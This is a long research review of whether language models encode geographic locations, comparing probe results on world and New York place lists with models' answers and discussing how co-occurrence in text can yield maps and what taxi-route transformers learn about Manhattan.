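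Some evidence suggests that asking where a city is makes its location easier for a probe to recover. Decoupes and Guille found that probes did better when the text before the city's name asked where the city was, and usually best when it asked for coordinates. Gurnee and Tegmark saw little or no benefit from such prompts, possibly because they probed earlier layers. The last layer mostly serves to predict the next token, so it may contain more information about location when that token is likely to be part of a coordinate.

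A large gap between probe results and models' answers isn't always about location. *Geo-Spatial Concept Probing of Large Language Models* (Radouane, Moreno and Tamine, 2026) asked eight small models about 506 wards in English cities, for instance whether one ward was west of another, close to it or bordered it. The models answered 48% to 56% of yes-or-no questions correctly, about what guessing would achieve. Llama-3.1-8B answered 72% of three-option questions correctly, but only 49% when an answer counted only if the model also got the opposite question right.

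Probes of most of these models were over 99.9% accurate, but they predicted only the kind of relation a question asked about, such as distance, direction or both. A rule that looks for words such as "west" and "close" in the question would do as well without knowing any geography, so the spelling floor for this task is close to 100%. The result therefore doesn't show that the models know where the wards are but fail to say so.

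Radouane and colleagues also found that answers can go wrong for reasons unrelated to location. They counted wards as close if they were within about 48 km of each other, but Llama-3.1-8B answered as if the limit were 17 km. Scoring it by the 17 km limit raised its accuracy on yes-or-no distance questions by about 8 points. Putting the coordinates, distance, direction and 48 km limit in the prompt raised a model's average accuracy by 2 points at most, so these models often failed even when given all the information they needed.

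### Recent models in New York

Few published studies test 2026 models on places within New York without maps or web search, and those that do are small. A pilot in *LimoBench* (Choudhary, Peng and colleagues, 2026) comes closest to a test of coordinates. GPT-6 Luna and Gemini 3.8 Flash had to convert place names into coordinates and coordinates into places, with ten questions of each kind in each of four American cities. Average errors ranged from hundreds of metres to several kilometres, and were generally smaller in New York and Chicago than in Indianapolis and West Lafayette, a university town in Indiana.

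Even an average error of 3 km would be good for New York. If sites have a spread of 8 km along each axis, as assumed earlier, this error corresponds to an R² of about 0.91, the same as the Llama-2-70B probe's score for the whole world. In West Lafayette, where the test area is under 6 km wide, always guessing the centre would give an average error of only about 2 km, so answers with an error of 3 km would contain no useful information about where things are in the town.

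Answers therefore don't show the sharp drop in precision for New York that the probes do. The average error was 864 km for LLaMA-13B on cities worldwide, 87 km for the best model in France, and at most several kilometres in the American cities. Those errors are about 4% of the distance to the opposite side of the Earth, 9% of the width of France and probably less than 10% of the width of New York. But the tests of smaller areas used newer models, which could hide a real decline, and ten questions about a city can't represent 20,000 obscure sites. Asking a current model for the coordinates of the sites in Gurnee and Tegmark's test set would allow a direct comparison, but no one appears to have published such a test.

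Models score much lower on the main benchmark from Choudhary and colleagues, which covers only West Lafayette. GPT-6 Luna answered 3.1% of the questions correctly without tools and 99.3% with access to a map database. Extra reasoning made little difference. Many questions require a route length or a complete list of nearby places, so a model could know roughly where everything is and still fail them.

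Restaurant recommendations are a less direct measure of what models know about neighbourhoods. In *Large language models create an uneven informational layer over cities*, Chen, Weng and Moro (2026) asked five models for places to eat in 304 neighbourhoods of five American cities, including New York. About 24% of the restaurants that GPT-6 Luna named didn't match any real local establishment, compared with 35% for the older GPT-4o-mini. In New York, invented restaurants were rarest in Manhattan and more common in several outer-borough neighbourhoods.

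GPT-6 Luna can usually name a real restaurant in a given neighbourhood, which requires some knowledge of location at a scale of a few kilometres. But about 91% of the real restaurants in a typical neighbourhood never appeared in its answers, even after hundreds of requests from different imaginary customers. The model may have information about where those restaurants are but tend to name others. When the prompt listed 100 real restaurants to choose from, the five models still left out 41.5% of them on average.

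## Is the drop due to small distances, or to obscure and ambiguous places?

Language models can sometimes be accurate over short distances. When Abbasi and colleagues asked GPT-4o for the coordinates of a monument in Innsbruck, its typical error was only 268 m. But people write much more about that monument than about most of the sites on Gurnee and Tegmark's New York list. The low probe score for New York could come from short distances, the obscurity of the sites, or names that fit more than one place.

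### How the lists differ apart from scale

Only the world list has a minimum number of Wikipedia page views, and page views are a reasonable guide to how familiar a name is to a model. *Large Language Models Systematically Favor Popular Options* (2026) measures familiarity as the average log-probability a model gives the tokens of a name. Across 22 models, the rank correlation between this measure and page views averaged 0.70 and ranged from 0.51 to 0.85. Generic names would distort the measure for the New York sites, because a phrase like "City Hall" is predictable even for a model that has no information about the building in Manhattan.

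The names also differ. Those on the world list come from Wikipedia titles, as Barenholtz notes, and no two Wikipedia articles can have the same title. The city government, which supplied the New York list, has less reason to avoid duplicates. For example, several boroughs have a Public School 20, and many churches are named after the same saint.

### Famous and obscure places at each scale

For Llama-2-7B, at least a rough score exists for three of the four combinations of fame and scale:

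| | Across the world | Within New York |
|---|---|---|
| Better-known places | 0.89 for latitude, 0.90 for longitude | No published score |
| Lesser-known places | 0.70 for latitude, 0.71 for longitude | 0.22 for both together (mostly obscure sites) |

The world scores come from Barenholtz, who compared places that have a vector in Wikipedia2Vec, a 2018 set of word and article vectors, with places that don't. Each article's vector is based on the words around links to that article and on the articles it is linked with. About 89% of the places on the world list have a vector. Barenholtz trained one probe on all the training places, then scored it separately on 5,995 test places with a vector and 695 without. If both groups are equally spread out, the typical error is about a third of the spread for places with a vector and just over half for places without one.

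This is the closest thing to a test of obscurity at a fixed scale, but all 695 places still passed the page-view filter, so they are probably much better known than a typical New York site. Some may also lack a vector only because their article is too new or their name didn't match the article's title.

The places without a vector are also harder to locate from their names alone. Barenholtz averaged the GloVe vectors of the words in each name. GloVe vectors are computed from how often words appear near each other in text. The averages contain nothing about the particular place, yet their scores also fell, from 0.48 to 0.34 for latitude and from 0.55 to 0.28 for longitude. Some of Llama-2's drop may therefore occur because the names are less informative, rather than because the model saw less text about the places.

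Even taken at face value, the drop of 0.19 is less than a third of the 7B model's 0.66 drop from the world to New York. Greater obscurity could explain the rest, but these data can't show that it does.

The probe's score on famous sites within New York is missing. The monument in Innsbruck is also a famous site within a city, but that test measured a newer model's answers rather than its hidden states. Matching the New York list against Wikipedia would identify the sites that have articles. The probe should do about as badly on these sites as on the rest if short distances cause the low score, and much better on them if obscurity does. No one appears to have published this comparison.

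### Could distance alone explain the score?

Suppose that a model stores all locations on a single world map, and that every location on it has an independent random error of the same size. The probe on Llama-3-8B that predicted positions on a globe missed by 860 km on average, or roughly 700 km along each axis. If the New York sites have a spread of 8 km, as assumed earlier, the best weighted sum of such coordinates would score

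$$R^2 = \frac{\sigma^2}{\sigma^2+e^2} = \frac{8^2}{8^2+700^2} \approx 0.0001$$

A map this imprecise would be useless within the city, but the model could still score well above zero, because the spelling of the names alone gives a score of 0.33. An imprecise world map plus spelling cues would produce roughly the score that Llama-2-70B gets, so small distances alone could still explain the drop.

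But the errors of neighbouring places are probably correlated. If a model places all of New York 500 km too far west, a probe fitted to the city will correct for this, leaving only the errors in where sites are relative to each other. Those could be far smaller than the world error suggests. So the world results don't show whether short distances are the problem.

### Ambiguous names

Gurnee and Tegmark tested one kind of ambiguity by changing the text before each name. In the standard version, the model receives only the name and a marker for the beginning of the text. They compared this with several alternatives:

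| Change to the input | Effect on the probe's score |
|---|---|
| Asking for the place's latitude and longitude | Little or none |
| Asking where in the United States or New York City the place is | Little or none |
| Adding ten random tokens, drawn separately for each name | A surprisingly large drop |
| Writing the name in capital letters (some datasets only) | A smaller drop |

The question about New York was meant to help with ambiguous names such as "City Hall". It should have helped if the model had information about the right building but retrieved information about other city halls. The results with random tokens show that earlier text can change the hidden state at the end of a name, so the question could have had an effect.

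Gurnee and Tegmark suggest that capital letters interfere with combining a name's tokens into a whole. A name in capitals is usually split into different, less familiar tokens. This would lower the score if the model has to recognise a name before it can retrieve a location, although it would also make cues such as "Bronx" harder to use.

The hint in this experiment can only help if the model has information about the New York site, so it wouldn't help with a church that the training text barely mentions. It also doesn't help when two sites within the city share a name, because "New York" applies to both.

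Names shared by several sites within the city probably explain only a small part of the drop. If *k* sites share a name and are scattered independently across the city, the best guess for each is their average position, so even a predictor with a perfect map would get an R² of only 1/*k* on those sites. Its R² would be 0.5 if every name on the list belonged to two sites, and a typical name would have to belong to about three to bring it down to 0.36. But the list contains many distinctive names, such as the Borden Avenue Bridge. Counting the duplicates in the public data would settle how much of the drop they explain.

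At world scale, knowing which place a name refers to matters more. In Barenholtz's comparison, averaging the Wikipedia2Vec vectors of the words in each name gave 0.61 for latitude and 0.66 for longitude. Using the Wikipedia2Vec vector of the correct article instead gave 0.79 for both. This improvement has two sources, because an article's vector identifies the place and also contains associations specific to it. The comparison can't be repeated for the whole New York list because most of the sites probably have no article.

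### How much text mentions a place

We could test the effect of obscurity directly by counting how often each place appears in the training text and comparing that count with the probe's error. Godey, de la Clergerie and Sagot considered this in *On the Scaling Laws of Geographical Representation in Language Models*, but ambiguous names would have made the counts unreliable. For example, a search for the Swiss town of Fully would also find every use of the English word "fully".

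They counted country names instead. They searched 3.5 million samples from the Pile, the Pythia models' training data, and found 15 million matches covering 98% of the countries on the world list. They then compared these counts with the squared error of the probe's prediction for each place. Places in frequently mentioned countries tended to have smaller errors, but the correlation was mild, and it was not statistically significant for the smallest Pythia model.

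A place's own population had no correlation with the error. This counts against the idea that bigger places are easier to locate because more is written about them. But population is a poor measure of how often a place appears in English text, where a small English town may come up more than a Chinese city of a million people. Squared error also gives most weight to the worst predictions, which could hide a relationship among the others.

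Every place in a country gets the same count, so the country counts also can't show whether the probe locates famous places in New York better than obscure ones nearby. They may only show that models identify frequently mentioned countries more reliably.

In *On Linear Representations and Pretraining Data Frequency in Language Models*, Merullo, Smith and colleagues (2025) measured exposure more closely, but for facts expressed in words rather than coordinates. They studied 24 kinds of fact, such as the capital of a country or the constellation of a star. For each kind, they fitted a linear formula that approximates how a model gets from the subject to the answer. They then used it to edit the subject's hidden state and recorded how often the edit changed the model's answer to the intended one.

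The success rate of edits correlated more strongly with how often subjects and answers appeared together in training (0.82) than with how often the subjects appeared at all (0.66). Edits worked over 90% of the time once the average subject-answer pair had appeared about 1,000 times for OLMo-7B, 2,000 times for GPT-J (6 billion parameters) and 4,000 times for OLMo-1B.

A site's borough is a similar kind of fact, and an obscure church probably appears alongside its borough far fewer than 1,000 times, which supports Gurnee and Tegmark's explanation. But a linear method can miss facts that a model has learned. OLMo-7B named a star's constellation correctly 84% of the time when the prompt included five examples, although the average star and its constellation had appeared together only about 21 times. The edits worked for 44% of stars. A linear probe could likewise underestimate what a model has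 learned about rarely mentioned sites.

Models differ in how much better they recall facts about popular subjects. *Beyond Questions* (2026) sorts 600 subjects into three groups by the number of statements about them in Wikidata, a public database of facts. Recall, the share of the reference facts a model produced, was 0.34 for GPT-5.4 in the two less popular groups and 0.47 in the most popular. For Llama 4 Scout, it was about 0.09 in all three. These are general facts, and no study from 2025 or 2026 seems to relate how often individual places appear in text to how accurately a model locates them within a city.

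### Larger models and more text

Godey and colleagues fitted world probes to models from 11 families, including GPT-2, OPT, Pythia, BERT and Llama-2. Scores rose with size in every type of model they tried, and even tiny models gave a recognisable map. Ruder notes in *Do LMs Represent Space and Time?* that much older and smaller models already encoded locations. The location information therefore seems to improve gradually with size rather than appear suddenly.

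Probe errors fell on every continent as the Pythia models grew, but the gaps between continents didn't close much. Godey and colleagues also found that the Gini coefficient, a measure of inequality that is 0 when every country has the same error, rose with model size. The coefficient can rise even when every country's error falls. For example, if one country's error falls from 4 to 1 and another's from 12 to 6, the second goes from three times the first to six times. If the same pattern holds within cities, larger models may improve proportionally more on the sites that they already locate well.

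Gurnee and Tegmark base their forecast of detailed city maps on New York, where the largest model has the greatest relative advantage. Its R² there is about 1.6 times the 7B model's, whereas the two models' scores are nearly equal for the world.

But moving from the 7B to the 70B model reduces the unexplained variation less for New York than for any other dataset in the study. The reduction is 18% for New York, compared with 25% for the world, 32% for the United States, and 23% to 46% for the three datasets about dates.

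*GPSBench* shows the same pattern in models' answers. Given a pair of coordinates, GPT-4.1 named the right city 16.8% of the time and GPT-4.1-mini 4.7%. They named the right country 85.4% and 82.1% of the time. The larger model made 13% fewer mistakes about the city and 18% fewer about the country, even though its score was over three times as high for cities and only slightly higher for countries.

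If every tenfold increase in size removed another 18% of the unexplained variation, a model would need about ten such increases beyond 70B to match the world score. That is impractically large, and three models are far too few to establish a trend. So the New York result gives little reason to expect that size alone will produce city maps, especially since larger models may just make better use of the spelling of names.

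The amount of training text may matter as much as model size. Gurnee and Tegmark also probed six Pythia models with up to 6.9 billion parameters and found that they represented location much less accurately than Llama-2. They suspect this is because Pythia was trained on 300 billion tokens and Llama-2 on 2 trillion. Size can't explain the gap between the largest Pythia model and Llama-2-7B, which are almost the same size. But the two families also learned from different collections of text, which could explain the gap too.

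Two results from Godey and colleagues suggest that composition matters. BERT-Large, with 336 million parameters, did as well as Pythia-1B, which is three times larger. BERT learned from English Wikipedia and a collection of books, and the world list also comes from Wikipedia. Multilingual models, by contrast, did worse than other models of similar size, even though their training text probably covers more of the world. (BERT also reads text in both directions, so its advantage may not come from the data.)

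Results from Merullo and colleagues give some support to the forecast of city maps. OLMo-7B needed only about a quarter as many joint mentions as OLMo-1B, so a much larger model might learn the locations of sites that Llama-2 saw too rarely. Merullo and colleagues caution that three models aren't enough to establish an effect of size. A larger model would also still need text that connects a site to its surroundings, and such text may not exist for a small church or a housing block.

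## How does text teach a model where places are, and what does it lack within a city?

Text can convey where places are without giving coordinates, because people tend to mention nearby places together. An article about Memphis is more likely to mention Nashville than Seattle. Over many articles, these differences are enough to reconstruct a rough map, and psychologists did this with newspapers long before large language models existed.

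### Maps from newspapers

*Language Encodes Geographical Information* (Louwerse and Zwaan, 2009) studied 50 large American cities using samples of three newspapers from the mid-1990s. Each sample had 3 to 5 million words. Two cities may never share a paragraph in a sample that small, so the study used latent semantic analysis to compare the contexts in which the cities appeared. This method counts how often each word occurs in each paragraph and compresses the counts into 300 numbers per word. Memphis and Nashville can then get similar numbers because both appear near "Tennessee", even if no paragraph mentions both. A second program arranged the 50 cities in two dimensions, with similar cities close together.

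This sheet has no compass directions, because a map and its mirror image fit the similarities equally well. Louwerse and Zwaan fitted it to the real map and found a correlation of 0.53 for the Wall Street Journal, 0.43 for the Los Angeles Times and 0.28 for the New York Times. Squaring these correlations gives the share of variation explained, about 28%, 18% and 8%.

Newspaper stories often open with the name of a city and its state, which could produce some of the similarity. Louwerse and Zwaan therefore also counted how often two cities appeared within a few words of each other in a trillion words of web text. The correlation was 0.32. Direct co-occurrence also carries information about location, but matching the result from shared context took a collection about 250,000 times larger.

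Recchia and Louwerse (2014), in *Grounding the Ungrounded*, raised the newspaper correlations above 0.6, mainly by leaving out short articles. They did much better when they added the true coordinates of 1,283 other American towns and cities. For each of the original 50 cities, they found the towns that appeared with it most often in the web text, relative to how common both names were. They then averaged those towns' coordinates, ignoring outliers. The correlation ranged from 0.78 to 0.91, depending on how many towns they averaged.

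A location probe combines the same two ingredients: resemblances that come from text, and the true coordinates of its training places.

### From co-occurrence to coordinates

It is less obvious why a weighted sum should be enough to recover the coordinates. Karkada and colleagues derive an answer for static word vectors such as GloVe, in which each word has one fixed list of numbers. Let *P<sub>i</sub>* be the frequency of word *i* and *P<sub>ij</sub>* the frequency with which words *i* and *j* appear close together. If the words were unrelated, *P<sub>ij</sub>* would equal *P<sub>i</sub>P<sub>j</sub>*. The excess over that is

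$$M_{ij} = \frac{P_{ij}-P_iP_j}{\tfrac{1}{2}(P_{ij}+P_iP_j)} \approx \log\frac{P_{ij}}{P_iP_j}$$

Common methods for making word vectors choose them so that multiplying two words' vectors together, number by number, and adding up the results gives approximately *M<sub>ij</sub>*. The theory's main assumption is that for places, the excess depends only on how far apart they are:

$$P_{ij} = P_i\,P_j\,f(\text{distance between } i \text{ and } j)$$

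Two pairs of towns 100 km apart would then have the same excess, wherever they are on the map.

Take five invented towns, A to E, spaced 100 km apart along a road. Suppose that *M* is 1 for a town with itself and halves with every 100 km, so it is 0.5 for neighbours and 0.0625 for A and E. Neighbouring towns then appear together about 1.7 times as often as chance would predict, and A and E about 1.06 times. Arrange these values in a five-by-five table, subtract the averages, and look for the patterns across towns that account for most of what remains. (These are the principal components of the towns' word vectors.) The three strongest are:

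| Town | True position (km) | Strongest pattern | Second | Third | Position estimated from the strongest pattern (km) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0 | −1.00 | 0.77 | 0.78 | 27 |
| B | 100 | −0.78 | −0.27 | −1.00 | 65 |
| C | 200 | 0.00 | −1.00 | 0.00 | 200 |
| D | 300 | 0.78 | −0.27 | 1.00 | 335 |
| E | 400 | 1.00 | 0.77 | −0.78 | 373 |

The strongest pattern accounts for 44% of the variation and rises steadily from one end of the road to the other. The second, with 26%, separates the ends from the middle, and the third, with 16%, goes back and forth along the road. A linear readout of the strongest pattern alone, 200 + 173 × the pattern's value, gives an R² of 0.96. Adding the third pattern removes the remaining error.

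With only five towns, a weighted sum of enough patterns could fit any positions, so the fit of a single pattern is more informative. If the strongest pattern were unrelated to the order of the towns, its R² would average about 0.25.

Karkada and colleagues prove the general version for evenly spaced words. The leading patterns are slow waves across the line or map, and weaker ones are faster waves that add detail. The paper also derives a limit on how much variation in position the best linear readout from the strongest patterns leaves unexplained. When the readout already uses many patterns, halving that limit takes about twice as many on a line and four times as many on a map. Coarse position is therefore easy to read out, but fine position depends on many weak patterns.

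Karkada and colleagues measured the excess for months and years in English Wikipedia and found that, as assumed, it falls roughly exponentially with the time between them. The years of the two world wars are an exception. So many articles discuss events of those years that the curve traced by the word vectors has kinks there.

The evidence for places is weaker. Karkada and colleagues assumed an exponential curve for how co-occurrence falls with distance among the 48 contiguous US states, rather than measuring it. They chose the curve's parameters by eye and compared the predicted patterns with those in word vectors, a text-embedding model and Gemma 2 2B. The maps look similar, with gradual changes across the country, but the comparison is visual. In Gemma, they had to drop the strongest pattern because it mostly separated states with two-token names, such as West Virginia, from the others.

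### Places that never appear together

Karkada and colleagues found another result that matters for obscure places. When they removed every direct co-occurrence between months from the statistics and recomputed the word vectors, the months still formed a circle in the right order.

The explanation is that many other words are seasonal. "Ski" appears more often near "December" than near "August", and "beach" more often near "August", so the order of the months can be recovered from how often each one appears near such words. Ten well-chosen seasonal words were enough to restore the circle, but the number words from "one" to "seventeen" were not. As more words were added, the error fell roughly in proportion to one over the square root of their number.

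Karkada and colleagues expect the same for geography. A model could learn that two villages are close because both appear near the name of the same river, dish or football club, even if the villages never appear in the same sentence. This fits the success of latent semantic analysis with small newspaper samples. Counting how often two places are mentioned together can therefore underestimate what text reveals about their locations.

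### What static word vectors contain

Barenholtz tested how much of this information is available without a language model by fitting probes to averaged word vectors for the names on the world list. With three widely used sets of vectors, the R² scores were 0.50 (GloVe), 0.56 (Word2Vec) and 0.59 (fastText), compared with 0.88 to 0.91 for the Llama-2 models.

These scores are no higher than the 0.61 that Garg's predictor got from the letters of the names. A probe on averaged word vectors can use some of the same cues, since it also learns from words that recur in names, so the scores alone don't show that the geography came from co-occurrence. Vectors for whole Wikipedia articles are better evidence, because they reflect the contexts in which people link to a particular place. The table compares the methods on the 5,984 test places that have such a vector.

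| Representation | R² (latitude / longitude) | Correlation within countries | Median error (km) |
|---|---|---|---|
| GloVe, averaged words | 0.48 / 0.55 | 0.07 / 0.05 | 3,480 |
| fastText, averaged words | 0.59 / 0.62 | 0.12 / 0.08 | 3,038 |
| Wikipedia article vectors | 0.79 / 0.79 | 0.25 / 0.11 | 2,448 |
| Pythia-2.8B | 0.77 / 0.81 | 0.21 / 0.13 | 1,192 |
| Llama-2-7B | 0.89 / 0.90 | 0.36 / 0.24 | 758 |

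The article vectors match Pythia's R², but their median error is twice as large, so Pythia must be close more often and occasionally very wrong. Pythia also has to work out which place a name refers to, while each article vector is already linked to the right place.

To find which words provide information about location, Barenholtz took about 16,000 common words, excluding country names and other geographic terms. He measured how similar each word's vector was to the vector of every place name, and whether that similarity changed with latitude or longitude. The strongest correlations were about 0.45. British spellings and the names of American universities separated east from west. Words such as "mozambican" and "dengue" were more similar to the names of places farther south. The northern words, which he doesn't try to interpret, included "theorem" and "xerox".

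He also removed the directions of certain groups of words from the GloVe vectors and refitted the probe. Removing the directions of country names lowered R² by about 0.09 for each coordinate, compared with 0.03 for latitude and 0.06 for longitude when he removed those of matched random words. Removing those of compass words, such as "north", lowered R² no more than removing those of random words. The signal therefore depends more on associations with countries than on statements about compass direction, but most of it remained after every removal, so it must be spread over many words.

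Llama-2's hidden states overlap heavily with these associations. Barenholtz predicted the hidden states from the static vectors and subtracted the predictions. This removed at most a third of the hidden states' variation, but the R² for predicting coordinates from them fell from 0.88 to between 0.27 and 0.39, depending on the static vectors and the coordinate. Removing the same amount of variation at random barely changed the R². Both kinds of vector encode which country a place is in, which probably accounts for most of the overlap.

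No one has published a New York score for static vectors. Barenholtz's results within countries suggest it would be low, apart from any accuracy that comes from street and borough names in the list. He has released a script that runs the comparison on any labelled list, so the prediction would be easy to check.

### Is decodable geography a world model?

In a post soon after Gurnee and Tegmark's 2023 preprint, the cognitive scientist Gary Marcus disputed their claim that language models learn world models. He accepted the results but argued that correlating the locations of cities with what people say about them is no substitute for a map. He pointed out that dozens of cities appear in the Atlantic on the probe's map, and that Louwerse and Zwaan had found geographic information in text years earlier.

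Marcus also doubted whether language models did better than older techniques, but later evidence is against him. In Barenholtz's comparison, Llama-2-7B's median error is about a quarter that of the best averaged word vectors.

The cities in the Atlantic are weaker evidence than they seem, because the positions on the plot come from the probe. If a hidden state contains signs of both Europe and North America, the probe's weighted sum will put the city between them, but that doesn't mean the model would describe the city as being at sea. Similarly, Marcus credits his collaborator Ernie Davis with the point that the map treats longitude as a line from −180° to 180° and never joins the ends, but Gurnee and Tegmark chose those coordinates. When jacob_drori trained a probe to predict points on a globe instead, that probe worked too.

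People's mental maps contain such errors too. Louwerse and Zwaan describe experiments in which people thought Reno was east of San Diego, when it is actually west, apparently because Nevada is mostly east of California. Errors that come from grouping places by region therefore don't rule out having a map of some kind.

Davis's other objection is harder to answer. He suggested taking a city that the probe puts in the ocean and asking the model how far that city is from one the probe places correctly. If the model relies on the positions the probe recovers, its answer should be wrong by a matching amount. Davis bet that it wouldn't be. If he is right, the positions are a by-product and the model works out distances some other way.

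The best reply to Davis's challenge comes from experiments that edit hidden states. Chen and colleagues changed which countries a classifier favoured for Tokyo, and Heinzerling and Inui shifted the coordinates that a model gave for well-known places. These effects are more than correlations, but they don't fully meet the challenge. An edit that moves Tokyo would also have to consistently change the model's answers about its distance from Seoul, its time zone and the flight time to Sydney.

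Part of the disagreement is about what counts as a world model. Gatti et al. (2022), in *Spatial representations without spatial computations*, argue that geographical maps can be formed from language without any spatial computation. If Karkada and colleagues are right, compressing the statistics of place names produces coordinates, so a model that learns those statistics can also have a map. Barenholtz argues that successful decoding can't show that a language model has a world model, because static vectors pass many of the same tests, but he doesn't claim that language models lack one.

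For precision within a city, it matters less what we call the result than how finely the statistics vary over space.

### What the theory requires within a city

No one appears to have measured how the co-occurrence of New York sites changes with the distance between them, so the following requirements are inferences from the theory.

**The sites must appear often enough.** Under the theory's main assumption, the number of joint mentions depends on the product of the two names' frequencies. If two churches are as far apart as two museums, but writers mention each church a hundredth as often as each museum, the churches will appear together only a ten-thousandth as often. The sites on the New York list make about 197 million pairs, most of which probably never appear together in any text.

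Shared context reduces this problem considerably. Joint mentions of a church and "Flatbush", a neighbourhood in Brooklyn, fall only in proportion to the church's own frequency, by a factor of 100 rather than 10,000. A model could therefore locate the church more easily through the names of its neighbourhood and street than through other obscure sites.

Louwerse and Zwaan's newspaper maps give some evidence that frequency matters. The correlations were between 0.20 and 0.49 for the least-mentioned cities and between 0.41 and 0.66 for the most-mentioned. However, the most-mentioned groups contained only five to seven cities each, so their correlations are very uncertain.

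**To map a city, a model needs co-occurrence to fall over a few kilometres.** The curve that Karkada and colleagues assumed for the states drops by about 63% over 20 degrees of latitude, or roughly 2,200 km. If the same curve applied inside New York, *M* would be only 0.8% lower for sites 20 km apart than for sites 2 km apart. Detecting a difference that small in a single pair would take on the order of 10,000 joint mentions or more. Pooling evidence from many words would help, but a map of the city needs a second, much steeper decline at short distances.

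Such a decline seems likely. People who write about a Brooklyn school mention nearby streets and parks far more than they mention the Bronx, and restaurant reviews and property listings are full of local names. It is unclear whether the decline continues within a single borough or neighbourhood.

How co-occurrence declines with distance also determines whether a probe can recover a map or only which borough each site is in. If sites in the same borough appear together more often than sites in different boroughs, but distance otherwise makes no difference, the leading patterns have one value for each borough and don't order the sites within it. If co-occurrence declines smoothly with distance, the leading patterns also vary within boroughs, and a linear readout can recover positions there.

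**The surrounding words must differ from one part of the city to another.** This is probably where text about a city falls furthest short of text about the world. Countries differ in language, currency, climate, spelling and institutions, so almost any passage about a place offers clues to its country. A church in Queens and one in the Bronx share nearly all of these. Passages about them differ in a smaller set of words, such as the names of neighbourhoods, streets, subway lines and local politicians, and a brief mention of an obscure site may contain none of them.

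**Other reasons for mentioning two sites together must not outweigh distance.** Hospitals appear with other hospitals, and famous museums appear together in guides however far apart they are. Karkada and colleagues show that, in their model, an attribute that affects co-occurrence independently of position occupies separate directions in the word vectors, so it need not distort the map. Within a city, attributes often depend on position, since theatres cluster in Midtown Manhattan and large housing projects are more common in some areas than in others. Heavy coverage could also distort the map around famous districts, as it does around the years of the world wars.

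In the newspaper study, estimates from the Los Angeles Times were worse for western cities than those from the two New York papers, but better for midwestern ones. More local coverage did not make the local map more accurate. New York is one of the most written-about cities in the world, but that alone doesn't guarantee that the text reflects distances.

**Each name must refer to one place.** Recchia and Louwerse dropped towns whose names were ordinary English words or were shared with another sizeable town. Karkada and colleagues found that the word vector for "May" did not fit the pattern of the other months, because "may" is also a verb. A language model can use context to separate the meanings, and in Gemma the distortion faded when the prompt said the word was a month. But a static vector for "City Hall" would average every city hall in the text.

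Most of these requirements could be tested directly with an open training collection. Researchers could count how often pairs of distinctively named New York sites appear in the same passage, correct for how common the names are, and plot the result against distance. Repeating the count with neighbourhood and street names in place of the second site would measure the context that sites share. If the curve went flat beyond a few hundred metres, text would contain little more than clusters of immediate neighbours. A step at the borough boundary would suggest that text mainly reflects which borough a site belongs to. A smooth decline over 10 or 20 km would mean that the statistics contain a map that Llama-2 did not learn or the probe did not recover.

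The theory covers only which words appear near each other, but language models also learn from what sentences state. A single page giving a church's address could in principle locate it to within a block, even if the church is rarely mentioned. To use the address, however, a model must already have learned where the street runs and how its numbers progress, and ordinary text seldom describes street layouts in full.

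## Can a transformer learn a street-level map when its training data contain one?

Several teams have trained transformers, the type of network that Llama-2 uses, on data that describe a city's layout in detail. If these models fail to form a precise map, the network's design may limit precision. If they succeed, the low New York score is more likely due to detail missing from ordinary text.

### Taxi routes through Manhattan

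Vafa, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluating the World Model Implicit in a Generative Model*, trained transformers from scratch on routes through Manhattan, which they represented as 4,580 intersections joined by 9,846 street segments. Each training example gives an origin, a destination and a list of turns, each in one of eight compass directions, such as "N NW NE E". It doesn't include coordinates, street names or the intersections along the way, so a model has to infer the street layout from the endpoints and turns alone.

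The three training datasets are built from records of real taxi rides. The first contains the shortest path for each trip (120 million tokens). The second contains shortest paths after random changes to the length of each street, which imitate traffic (1.7 billion tokens). The third contains random walks (4.7 billion tokens).

All three models chose a legal next turn almost every time, and 96% to 99% of their complete routes were valid for trips that weren't in their training data. The model trained on shortest paths found the true shortest path 97% of the time.

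Vafa and colleagues argue that legal turns are weak evidence that a model has learned a map. They describe a version of Connect Four with 1,000 rows and seven columns, in which players can drop a disc into any column that isn't full. A program that picks columns at random, with no information about the board, would make a legal move in more than 99% of positions.

Their stricter test compares two partial routes of equal length that reach the same intersection on the way to the same destination. The same turns are legal after both, so a model with a coherent map should accept the same continuations. The random-walk model did so in only half the cases, and the other two models did so in 10% or fewer.

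They also tried to draw the map that each model's routes implied. A program traced 6,400 generated routes on the real map. Where a route included a turn that doesn't exist, the program added a new street, choosing its endpoint to make as much of the remaining route valid as possible. The random-walk model's map included streets labelled north-west that headed east, and others that would need flyovers. As a control, they added random errors to correct routes at the same rate, and the map drawn from those routes was much closer to the real one. They concluded that the model was very far from recovering Manhattan's streets.

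Detours caused further failures. When random legal detours replaced 10% of the turns, the shortest-path model's share of valid routes fell from 99% to 8%. The random-walk model was unaffected at that rate, but its share of valid routes fell to 74% when random detours replaced three-quarters of the turns, and to 51% when each detour was instead the legal turn the model rated least likely.

### The map inside the random-walk model

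The stricter tests measure the models' outputs. In *World Modeling in Transformers*, Beckmann, Queloz and Freitas (2026) instead examined the hidden states of the random-walk model and reached nearly the opposite conclusion. They argue that the model has an accurate map but sometimes fails to track its position on it.

They first averaged the model's hidden states at each intersection over many rides. If *c<sub>v</sub>* is the average for intersection *v* and *c̄* is the average over all intersections, then

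$$u_v = c_v - \bar{c}$$

is the direction that sets intersection *v* apart. To read the taxi's position from a new hidden state, they looked for the nearest average. At layer 18, this picked the right intersection, out of about 4,500, for 99.7% of hidden states on held-out rides. Accuracy was at least 90% for 99.6% of the intersections.

Both teams agree that the position is readable, since Vafa and colleagues had recovered it 99% of the time with a linear probe. They disagree about whether the model has learned how the intersections connect. Beckmann and colleagues tested this in two ways:

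- They added one intersection's direction to the hidden states, gave the model a turn, and measured which intersection's direction grew most. The correct next intersection ranked first for 76.6% of 8,934 streets and in the top five for 93.3%.
- They trained a linear probe for each compass direction to predict the next intersection from the hidden state during an ordinary ride. At intersections left out of the probes' training, the predictions were right 89.2% of the time.

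A random guess among the 4,516 candidates would be right about 0.02% of the time.

In the teleportation test, they changed the position the model had recorded. Suppose the taxi is at intersection X, one turn from its destination. Intersection T is also one turn from the destination, but the turn is different. At layer 11, they subtracted 1.5 times X's direction from the hidden state and added 1.5 times T's. If the model relies on these directions to choose turns, it should pick the turn that leads from T to the destination.

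It did so in 93% of 200 cases, compared with 0% without the edit and 8% when the edit used the directions of random intersections. In a larger set of cases, the edit worked at least once for 99.3% of the intersections tested, and more than half the time for 94%. This is much stronger evidence that the model uses its representation of location than the edit that moved Tokyo in GPT-Neo.

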